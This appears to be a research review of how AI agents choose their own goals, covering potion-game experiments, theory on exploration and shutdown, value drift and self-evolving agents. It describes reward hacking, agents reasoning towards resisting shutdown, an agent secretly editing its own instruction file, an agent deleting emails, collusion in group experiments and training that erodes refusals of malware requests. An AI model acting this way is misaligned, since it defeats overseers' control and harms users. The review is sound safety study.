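Molinaro and colleagues tested which goals language models choose for themselves, using a game from their earlier study of people. A player chooses one of six potions and tries to brew it by selecting two or four ingredients in the right order. The flask fills only if the order is correct. Knowing some recipes helps players work out others. After 12 practice rounds, players have 144 rounds in which they can choose any potion. In a surprise test, they then have to brew every potion, including two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others.

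The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. Four were general-purpose models from 2025. The fifth, Centaur, is a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. The models played a text version of the game. The table gives averages, and the test scores cover the six original potions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
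|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Repeated the previous goal | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Goal entropy | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

Goal entropy measures how evenly a player spreads their choices, and is calculated here with natural logarithms. Its maximum for six potions is ln 6, or 1.79. An entropy of 1.67 is equivalent to choosing equally among about 5.3 potions, and 0.12 is equivalent to choosing among about 1.1.

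GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it again and again. This gave it more than twice the human success rate during learning, but about a third of the human score in the test. Its median test score was 17%, what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen3 32B behaved similarly. People failed more often while learning because they kept trying potions they hadn't mastered, although nobody had told them there would be a test.

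The preference for easy goals needs a baseline. In the version of the game that Molinaro and colleagues print, four of the six potions need two ingredients, so a player choosing at random would pick an easy one 67% of the time. Compared with that rate, people had no preference for easy potions, while GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B had a strong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 62% was similar to people's, but its most frequent choice was the first potion on the list in all 50 runs, and most runs consisted almost entirely of easy potions or almost entirely of hard ones. The average probably reflects which potion was listed first.

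Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It explored widely, learned nearly every recipe, and did not differ significantly from people in how often it chose easy potions and repeated itself. But its goal entropy was still lower than people's, and its runs were much more alike, with a standard deviation in test scores of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for people. Every model, including Gemini, differed more from the person most similar to it than people typically differed from each other.

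The game's instructions covered how to brew potions but not what counted as doing well. Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's repetition as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known way to get positive feedback. But a model would also have good reason to repeat a recipe that worked if it thought its assignment was to fill flasks. GPT-5's choices may therefore reflect how it interpreted the game as much as what it preferred, though people faced the same ambiguity and mostly chose to learn.

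The results could also depend on the settings, since GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. When the researchers let it reason in up to 100 words before each choice, it brewed correctly 99% of the time during learning, but it scored only 32% in the test and repeated its goal even more often. Qwen3 32B changed more, and its goal entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves raised Claude's success rate during learning from 7% to 45%, but it still chose the same goal almost every time.

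A newer model, GPT-5.4, did not behave more like people. The researchers set it to use a moderate amount of reasoning and had it play through a website like the one people had used. It chose easy potions 93% of the time, repeated its goal 84% of the time and scored 18% in the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that had failed. Trouble reading or operating the website might explain some of these results.

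The models also differed from one another in a second game, about when to give up on a goal. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal and lost their catch if they switched to another. People tended to persist too long. Gemini and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people, GPT-5 persisted more, and Centaur gave up too early. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. Gemini's similarity to people is harder to interpret here, because the human data were public and could have been in its training text.

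### No task at all

A list of six potions leaves an agent little room to invent goals. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no list and no task. Each agent ran for ten cycles, and its final message in one cycle became a note to itself in the next. It could only store memories and message a human operator. Szeider tested six models from 2025, with three runs each.

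Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, agents started **projects**. One running OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies from its own knowledge, designed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code in its reasoning and found four bugs.
- In four runs, agents **experimented on themselves**. One running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to send a message. It read its memory instead, and then revised the experiment.
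- In seven runs, agents **philosophised about their own nature**. One running Claude Opus 4.1 moved from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship stays the same when all its parts are replaced, to theories of consciousness.

The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 were spent on projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical. Grok 4 had one run of each kind.

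The instructions gave the agents some direction, so these goals don't show what models would pursue without any influence. Each agent was told, "You have no external task and can do what you want", but the instructions also called it an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration". They said that it existed in cycles, that its memories lasted from one cycle to the next, and that it had to choose what to explore. An agent that knows little else about its surroundings has an obvious subject in itself. The instructions also ruled out doing nothing, which a system without goals might be expected to do.

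The operator's replies also influenced some runs, although the agents started all these conversations. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The Claude agent turned to the value of limited time after the operator mentioned being mortal.

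Three runs per model are also too few to establish a fixed tendency. A model that started projects only half the time would still do so in all three runs one time in eight. Szeider set the randomness of most models' output low, which makes repeated runs more alike than they would be under ordinary settings. The evidence that models differ from each other is stronger than the evidence that any one model is consistent, since all the models had the same instructions and tools and still behaved differently.

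No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session. They had little opportunity to do either, because the experiment ran for ten cycles and they could not act outside the conversation. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text, and does not claim that the agents are conscious.

### A stand-in for human interest

The potion game is the clearest evidence against using a model's choices in place of a person's. If researchers had used GPT-5 instead of students, they would have concluded that people stop exploring once they find something that works. Telling the models to act as students did not solve this. GPT-5 still repeated its goal 95% of the time, and Gemini went too far the other way, working through all six potions in order about ten times per run, compared with twice for people.

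The results apply less to OMNI, which asks a model to predict what people would find interesting, not to choose what it would do itself. Someone who dislikes chess can still predict which positions will interest a chess player. OMNI also checks whether a task is learnable. An agent that has mastered a recipe makes no further progress with it, so this check would remove the goal that GPT-5 kept choosing. The check would not correct a bias towards the first option on the list, or add variety if the model keeps suggesting meals.

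A model's knowledge of people is probably more useful in some settings than in others. LMA3's kitchen was full of things that people write about, and the language model readily described goals that a cook would recognise. In the game with six coloured potions, nothing in human writing indicates which potion is most interesting. That depends on what the player has learned so far, and most of the models seemed to make little use of this.

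Even a model that matched the average person would leave out the differences between people. Some of the 175 players mastered every potion and others learned very little, while the runs of a single model tended to look alike. A designer who uses one model to generate an agent's goals therefore gets that model's tendencies rather than a range of human interests. If Szeider's runs are typical, replacing o3 with Claude Opus 4.1 could turn an agent that designs algorithms into one that writes about its own identity, even though both models learned from human text.

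## How self-chosen goals could part from human values

An agent that chooses its own goals could let people down in four main ways:

- Its goals could be useless. The robot might spend months perfecting ways to stack the four tools, which nobody needs.
- It could do harm as a by-product of exploring. The robot might break the glass cabinet only because it has never done so.
- Its goals could be opposed to human values from the start. The robot might set out to keep its owner away from its off switch.
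- Its goals could be acceptable at first and become unacceptable later, which is value drift. The robot might begin with the puzzle box and, after a year of harder and harder locks, move on to the neighbours' front door.

None of these requires the agent to choose its own final ends. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that a designer can fix the final end, such as learning as much as possible, and still not know which goals the robot will set itself. They take a value to be a judgement about what someone morally ought to do, and argue that no robot can match human values completely, because somebody has to choose the values, the chosen values may conflict, people's values change, and a program may fail to capture the values' exceptions and background assumptions. An agent that never changes can therefore still part from human values if those values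 change.

Goals that violate nobody's values can still be useless and waste a lot of computation. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins may get lost in obscure theorems or useless proteins. It can be hard to know when to stop such a search. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Position* of FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs, which needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins.

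### Indifference

One argument for expecting worse than waste starts from how the agent ranks its options:

1. The agent chooses what to practise by a signal such as learning progress.
2. That signal depends only on the agent's record of errors or successes.
3. Two activities with the same record therefore get the same score, even if people welcome one and object to the other.
4. So the signal gives the agent no reason to prefer the activity that people welcome.

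Suppose the owner keeps letters in a desk drawer with the same kind of catch as the puzzle box. The robot's success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on both, so its learning progress is 0.3 for each. If these are its only goals, the selection rule in CURIOUS gives each half the robot's practice.

A novelty bonus can actively draw a robot toward things people want to protect. People tend to shut these things away, so the robot rarely sees them and the bonus for reaching them stays high. After the robot has opened the puzzle box 25 times, for example, the count bonus for opening it has fallen to 0.2, while the first look into the drawer would earn 1.

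Even if the intrinsic reward signal doesn't reflect human values, a designer may be able to build them into other parts of the agent. The designer can subtract 1 from the robot's reward for opening the drawer, which outweighs learning progress of 0.3, or leave the drawer out of the goals the robot can represent. Both solutions work well in a small, familiar room. They work less well for a robot that invents goals, because the designer has to anticipate everything it should leave alone, such as the drawer, the coat pockets and the neighbours' front door.

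Another reply applies to agents that get their goals from a language model. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) holds that present language models have no goals of their own, as part of a broader case against the idea that AI systems will turn on humanity. Living things must constantly maintain themselves, and natural selection has given them drives that serve this need. Language models produce answers for people, whose requests supply the goals.

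Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, however trivial or harmful, does not apply to these models. Language models learn human values along with human knowledge because their training texts contain both. A model asked to maximise the production of paperclips would not suggest human flesh as a raw material, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. For Heylighen, the real alignment problem is making sure that models apply the ethics they have learned when they help people.

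This is a good reason to expect fewer monstrous goals from a language model than from a random generator. It does not apply to a robot that selects goals by learning progress alone. It also gives less assurance against ordinary misconduct, because a plausible goal can still be impermissible. People in stories often open drawers, for example, but a model cannot learn from text whether a particular owner minds. Heylighen gives a similar example, in which a model tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to be able to prevent such obvious wrongs with further training.

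### Exploration

An agent that tries everything will eventually try something disastrous, but it may miss something better if it avoids everything unfamiliar. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about this dilemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

Their agent acts forever in a world that never restarts, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its value is the future reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on. The world can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, with probability 1,

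(best possible value from here) − (agent's value from here) → 0

The words "from here" make this a modest requirement. An agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could in the pit.

The theorem also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, which is that in the real world, no way of acting brings the agent's value ever closer to 1. Without it, an agent might find a source of nearly maximal reward and have no reason to try anything else.

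By the theorem, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, see any given event either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable opportunity keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, it becomes inaccessible.

The proof works by showing that the agent has to keep trying everything:

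1. Suppose the agent stops trying some plan, although the opportunity to try it keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the agent tries the plan once more, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, it passes up a value of 1 again and again, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable world.
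5. The agent must therefore try the plan infinitely often. If each separate try causes E with probability at least ε, the probability that E has not happened after n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero.

Suppose E is the breaking of the glass cabinet, and each dusting carries a 1% risk of breaking it. The chance that the cabinet survives is about 37% after 100 dustings and 0.004% after 1,000. A robot with the guarantee must also try pushing the cabinet deliberately, because it can't rule out a world in which the next push brings endless reward. The cabinet stays whole only if breaking it becomes inaccessible, for example because the owner gives it away or the robot loses the use of its arms. If E is the robot's own destruction, the robot ends up either destroyed or what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning so limited that it can no longer destroy itself.

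The theorem applies equally to harmless events, such as watering a plant. Exploration is dangerous because some events cannot be undone. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, as with the robot dog, whose toys returned to their places after every action. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption removes the danger a safe agent has to deal with.

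Few agents have the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues discuss three idealised designs, two of which are optimal only on average over time. For those two, a slightly weaker theorem shows that the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. The third design, Inq, comes from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). It explores with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain.

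Inq borrows its way of exploring from the knowledge-seeking agents of Laurent Orseau and colleagues. These agents have no outside reward, and their only goal is to learn about their environment (*AIXIjs*, 2017). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two versions. One maximises entropy, and noise distracts it in random environments. The other maximises information gain. Neither has to balance exploring against earning a reward. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both are strongly asymptotically optimal, by their own measure of value, in every deterministic computable environment.

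Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns outside rewards and includes random worlds, so it doesn't apply directly to these agents. A knowledge-seeker would also have a reason to delay its own destruction, because a destroyed agent learns nothing more. It would have no such reason to spare the cabinet unless it expected to learn more by leaving it intact.

Agents with weaker guarantees can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable world by its probability. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until it switches, at an unknown time, to always giving 1, but there is an even chance that it never switches. At the first step, trying the uncertain action has an expected value of about 0.59, against 0.5 for the safe one, so it is worth trying. After a failed try at step 100, the probability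 that the action will ever switch is 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it and may miss the better reward forever.

The natural response is therefore to give up the guarantee, as people seem to do. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, but never tested it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves its exploring to a mentor. But an agent that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unsafe. A robot that maximises the count bonus has no guarantee that holds in every computable world, yet it will still push the cabinet. The theorem also sets no time limit, so it cannot show that a robot with a ten-year working life will break anything.

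### Control

Empowerment, the measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes, gives the robot a reason to spare the cabinet. The same reward could give it a reason to resist its owner:

1. The agent acts to increase the empowerment it expects to have.
2. Once someone switches it off, its actions make no difference, so its empowerment is 0 bits.
3. While it is on, its empowerment is higher.
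4. It can foresee the switch-off and do something to prevent it.
5. So it has a reason to prevent it.

Whether the robot acts on this reason depends on how much empowerment it would have to give up. With the lamp, the tools and the cabinet, its empowerment is 4 bits. If the owner will switch it off with probability p, its expected empowerment is 4 × (1 − p) bits. Suppose it can guard the switch, but only from a spot where it can't reach the tools, which leaves it 2 bits. Guarding then gives it more expected empowerment only if p is above one half. If the robot could disable the switch and go back to work, any chance of a switch-off would give it reason to do so.

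The robot's world model must also include the switch, and the switch-off must fall within its horizon. The robot must expect to stay off, because a short pause that ended within the horizon might not reduce its empowerment. It must also be maximising its empowerment. Merely calculating the empowerment of a language-model agent, as Song and colleagues did, gives that agent no reason to do anything.

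The argument is a special case of a more familiar one, that staying on is useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a version by Turner and colleagues. In their models, shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so it leaves the agent the fewest options, and only very particular reward functions favour it. Turner and colleagues need this claim about reward functions because they don't assume that the agent values options for their own sake, whereas an empowerment reward makes the agent value them by design.

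*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way that staying on could become an end in itself. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, but it learns to treat steps towards shutting down as rewarding. It could then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the best case against drawing large conclusions from arguments that agents would resist shutdown. An agent can have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want, so it might accept shutdown even if staying on would serve another goal. To support fears of a catastrophe, the arguments would also have to show that agents resist shutdown when they are about to cause a catastrophe, even though it would defeat many of their own goals. The tests of language models that Thorstad reviews do not show this, and clearer instructions removed much of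 the resistance found in those tests.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The theorem rests on six assumptions about an agent's preferences, including that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it has tampered with its off button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. Thorstad answers with a dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when asked. Preferences can depend on a request, and an agent could likewise prefer to stay on unless someone asks it to stop.

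These replies work for agents whose designers have given them other goals or preferences. They do not help with an agent whose only reward is empowerment, because that reward depends only on the options the agent has left, not on anybody's wishes. The solution in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) does not help with such an agent either. In that paper, a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working if it is unsure how good its actions are and treats a person's decision to press the switch as evidence about that. An empowerment-seeking robot can calculate its reward for itself, so the owner's decision is no evidence that the reward is wrong.

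Heylighen would reply that no evolutionary pressure has given AI systems a drive to survive. That may be true of present language models, but an empowerment reward would give an agent something close to such a drive. Heylighen also argues that no machine could compute how to remove every possible obstacle to its goal, because there are endlessly many. But a robot could notice one switch without being able to remove every obstacle. The argument about empowerment is therefore sound, but it covers only agents built to maximise their own options that also understand what the switch does. It doesn't show that these agents would seek power over people more generally.

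### Change

A system can also pass every test today and cause harm later. Sheth and colleagues make this argument about open-ended AI, using a definition from Hughes and colleagues. A system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces, such as designs, theories or behaviours, are both novel and learnable. Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the product of time T from what the observer has learned by time t. Then

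novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T* with L(t, T*) > L(t, T)

learnable: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

An open-ended system will always go on to make products that are harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, but an observer who keeps watching will predict each product better. The random screen in the robot's room is not open-ended, because an observer soon has nothing left to learn from it.

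Sheth and colleagues then define the risk of a product as the harm that the observer expects from it:

R_t(A) = expected harm of product A, given what the observer knows at time t

The observer accepts a product if its risk is no higher than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

R_t(A at time t′) ≤ ε, but R_t(A at time t*) > ε

Suppose the owner accepts an expected loss of up to $10. In its first month, the robot props the puzzle box open with a tool, at an expected loss of $1. In its tenth month, it uses the same tool to lever the glass out of the cabinet, at an expected loss of $200. A test in the first month would have covered only the first behaviour.

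The formula is slightly weaker than the warning it is meant to express. Both risks depend on what the observer knows at time t, so an owner who thought of the cabinet in the first month could already have seen the problem. To cover harm that nobody could have foreseen, the second risk would have to depend on later knowledge.

More importantly, the formula defines a failure but doesn't prove that one will happen. Sheth and colleagues give a matching formula for alignment, which replaces harm with a measure of how badly a product fits human values. They state that this failure is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". A program that composed ever more intricate melodies could keep producing novel and learnable ones forever without harming anybody. The argument must also assume that the system can make harmful products and that nothing prevents it from doing so. This assumption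 is easier to believe of a system that makes discoveries in biology than of one that writes melodies.

Heylighen is generally unworried, but he describes one process that would push a changing system towards harm. If AI agents could copy themselves with small variations, selection would favour the ones that spread best, whether or not they were useful. Such agents could develop values of their own and compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the ability to copy themselves.

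Sheth and colleagues also cite reports about OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. One agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and people noticed only two weeks later. Another began deleting a user's emails after the program shortened its context and dropped an instruction to ask first. Only the first case resembles value drift, because the second agent was carrying on with its task without the lost instruction. But testing either agent before the change would have been equally misleading.

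The definition supports repeated testing, because an observer who keeps learning gets better at predicting what comes next. The argument therefore counts against certifying a system only once, and Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation. But the robot could change between tests, and even a prompt test would come too late to protect the cabinet. Sheth and colleagues also warn that long exposure to a system's output could shift people's own values. Tests might then show close agreement because people had moved towards the system.

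### Creativity and control

Designers accept some unpredictability because they want results they could not have specified. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes the resulting tension by distinguishing what the designer wants, what the program rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. The robot's owner might want useful skills and an undamaged room, while the program rewards learning progress. If closed containers have taught the robot the most, it might learn to open anything closed, and go on to open private drawers when it is moved into a house.

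In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of what the designer wants. In open-ended search, the reward is often only a guess about which conditions will lead to something valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or distributes research funds and influences the results only indirectly.

Their main example is evolution, which rewarded only survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control and care about justice and art. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth in human life comes from this break with what evolution rewarded. They conclude that it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow the reward that shaped them, which much safety research tries to prevent. One weakness of the comparison is that an agent's owner has interests the agent could harm by going its own way, whereas evolution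 has no interests.

Evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can control open-ended processes. Ecoffet and colleagues note that breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what such a process has already produced. But cane toads, released in Australia to control a pest, did great ecological damage and failed to control it. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations.

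Hughes and colleagues think the risks are worth facing because open-endedness is unavoidable on the way to superhuman AI. A system that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks must discover things that people don't know. They argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot do this endlessly, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the data will eventually find nothing new. The system therefore has to produce and test its own knowledge. They add that humanity will need such discoveries to manage the risks of AI, much as societies develop new norms and institutions over time.

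Hughes and colleagues also make human understanding part of the goal. If people can no longer learn from what a system produces, the system is no longer open-ended for them. This is a sensible standard for designers, but the definition can't enforce it, because a system that people had stopped understanding could carry on as before. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively without making it less open-ended.

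Sheth and colleagues go further and describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They offer no proof, and there seem to be exceptions. For example, replacing the cabinet's glass with unbreakable plastic would make the room safer while hardly slowing the robot or limiting what it could discover. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the trade-off being strict. They would accept weaker guarantees for art and games, and restrict exploration more tightly in robotics and science, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

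## What experiments show about drift

Evidence of value drift has to come from measuring the same system twice, on the same test and with the same instructions. Even then, a worse second score doesn't show that choosing its own goals changed the system, because any further training can change a model's behaviour. A fair comparison needs a second copy that gets the same amount of training on tasks somebody else chose:

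effect of self-chosen tasks = change after self-chosen tasks − change after assigned tasks

Suppose the robot opens its owner's private drawers in 2% of trials before a year of choosing its own goals, and in 12% afterwards. If an identical robot that practised goals from the owner's list goes from 2% to 10%, choosing its own goals accounts for only 2 points of the first robot's 10-point rise. The test should also separate willingness from skill, because a robot that always tried to open the drawers, and has only now learned to work the catch, will open them more often without any change in its values.

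### Models that write their own problems

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed before-and-after measurements in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested four models before and after training with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. They gave all four models harmful requests from three benchmarks: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (over 21,000). They gave only the two coding models the 160 requests for malicious software in RedCode-Gen. The table shows the share of safe responses or, for RedCode-Gen, the share of refusals.

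| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

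Every score fell, and SALAD-Bench is so large that chance can't explain drops of 6 to 9 points. The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests for malicious software to refusing one.

Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves on the two smaller models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually over the run, which suggests that the damage builds up with training.

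Two other systems gave similar results. AgentGen has a language model invent environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on them. Its 70-billion-parameter model also became less safe on a test of agents that use tools. SEAgent learns to operate a computer while a separate program uses its recent failures to set it harder tasks. After training, it completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 risky cases, up from 39.5%. It also began clicking on phishing websites, which it had avoided before training.

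### New goals or weaker refusals

These tests measure what a model does when a person asks for something harmful or when it encounters a hazard such as a phishing site. They don't record which goals the model would choose, so they can't show that its goals have changed. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from one model's training and found ordinary programming tasks and nothing harmful. They suggest that safety training is often shallow, and that further training that rewards only success at tasks can easily overwrite it.

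A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers collected the problems that the smaller coding model had solved correctly and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the solutions. Although this copy chose none of its training problems, its HarmBench safety score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, more than twice the drop after the usual Absolute Zero training, which lowered the score to 63.5%.

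The missing control is a model trained in the same way, for equally long, on problems that people wrote. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can improve reasoning without degrading safety. If that holds for the models in the table, something else about Absolute Zero must have caused the decline, possibly the self-made problems, and the control would help test this. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) shows that the comparison is practical. In it, agents trained on self-generated tasks scored 59.67 on the simulated apps of AppWorld, and agents trained on human-annotated tasks scored 62.65. Giving both kinds of agent the same safety tests would supply the control.

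Greater skill may also account for part of the decline in safety. On HEx-PHI, a language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted everything below 5 as safe, even though an answer graded 4 contains prohibited content. So a model that was equally willing to help but gave more complete answers would seem less safe. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8%, so one would expect it to complete more unsafe tasks too. But a separate measure of whether it intended the unsafe action also rose in most categories, which skill doesn't explain as easily.

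Shao and colleagues partly reversed the drop in safety by training the smaller base model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. This raised its HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to the original 64.0%. Overall, the results look more like weakened refusals combined with greater skill than like new goals.

### Memories of harmless work

An agent can also become less safe while its model's weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, using a model with 480 billion weights. The agent worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and stored summaries of what it had learned. The researchers then gave it the requests for malicious software. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the summaries, the agent neither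 refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

The two tests used different instructions, though. The first test's instructions said only that the model was a helpful coding assistant. The second's also told it to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task, which might itself discourage refusals. Small differences in set-up can matter a good deal on this test. Before it had accumulated anything, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, refused 36.3% of the same requests in one of the study's experiments and 46.3% in another.

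In a later study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of harmless web and household tasks, and all seven models tested became more likely to carry out harmful tasks. As a better control for prompt length, they also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length for five of the models. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful web tasks with neither, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the memories therefore matters, not just the length of the prompt.

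Zhao and colleagues then examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the memories encouraged the agent to get on with the task. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, they mainly corrected formatting mistakes that had kept the agent from finishing, which is again an improvement in skill. Adding memories of refusing harmful tasks made the agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless requests. The researchers assigned all the tasks, so the study shows that experience can weaken caution even when agents don't choose their own goals.

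An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memories about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which past ratings favoured a bad decision. In one, a customer asks about the exchange policy and the agent issues a refund, because refunds have earned high ratings. None of the seven models made unsafe decisions without the memories, but with them several did in more than 60% of cases. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the experiment does not show that agents would accumulate such records on their own.

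In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's decisions were stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. The simulation covered a single scenario with ten test questions, so it illustrates how an abrupt change can happen but doesn't show how often.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. Ten made unsafe decisions more often with memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none with or without them. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% unsafe decisions in customer service but stayed at 0% in finance. Without memories, the ten models already made unsafe decisions in 40–80% of the sales cases, where the first study had found none, so this is not an exact replication.

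Warnings in the prompt had mixed effects. They reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe decisions from 100% to 0% in sales but left them at 100% in customer service, and they made two other models worse in sales. In the original SE-Agent experiment, telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%.

### The tipping-point experiments

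Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, propose that small departures from trained behaviour can reinforce themselves:

1. An agent departs from its training and earns a higher reward.
2. The program adds the action and the reward to the agent's history.
3. The history becomes part of the next prompt, as evidence of what works.
4. This makes another departure more likely, which adds more evidence.

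In a group, agents also see what the others did and what reward they got. If an action is rewarded only when enough agents take it, an early success can lead the others to try it, and an early failure can discourage them.

In the first experiment, agents worked on mathematics problems either by reasoning directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or by using a programming tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Han and colleagues trained two versions of a small model to favour the tool, one with preferred and rejected answers and the other with rewards. They tested all the models on 157 hard problems, with and without a history of easy ones.

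| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Trained on preferences | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Trained with rewards | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

After five rounds, the two trained versions had lost their advantage in accuracy, but it is less clear that they had abandoned human values. Their instructions were to maximise reward, and a correct answer on an easy problem earns a net reward of 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem worth 5, using the tool increases the expected net reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. But a sample prompt containing a hard problem lists the reward as 1.2, in which case the tool would have to raise the chance by about 42 points. An agent that read this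 prompt and skipped the tool may have been following its instructions.

In the second experiment, agents in groups of eight each chose whether to "collude". When success required four colluders, the original model initially chose to collude 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% and 35.7% for two versions trained against colluding. Over three rounds, collusion rose when success required two or four colluders and fell when it required six or eight. In one group of trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

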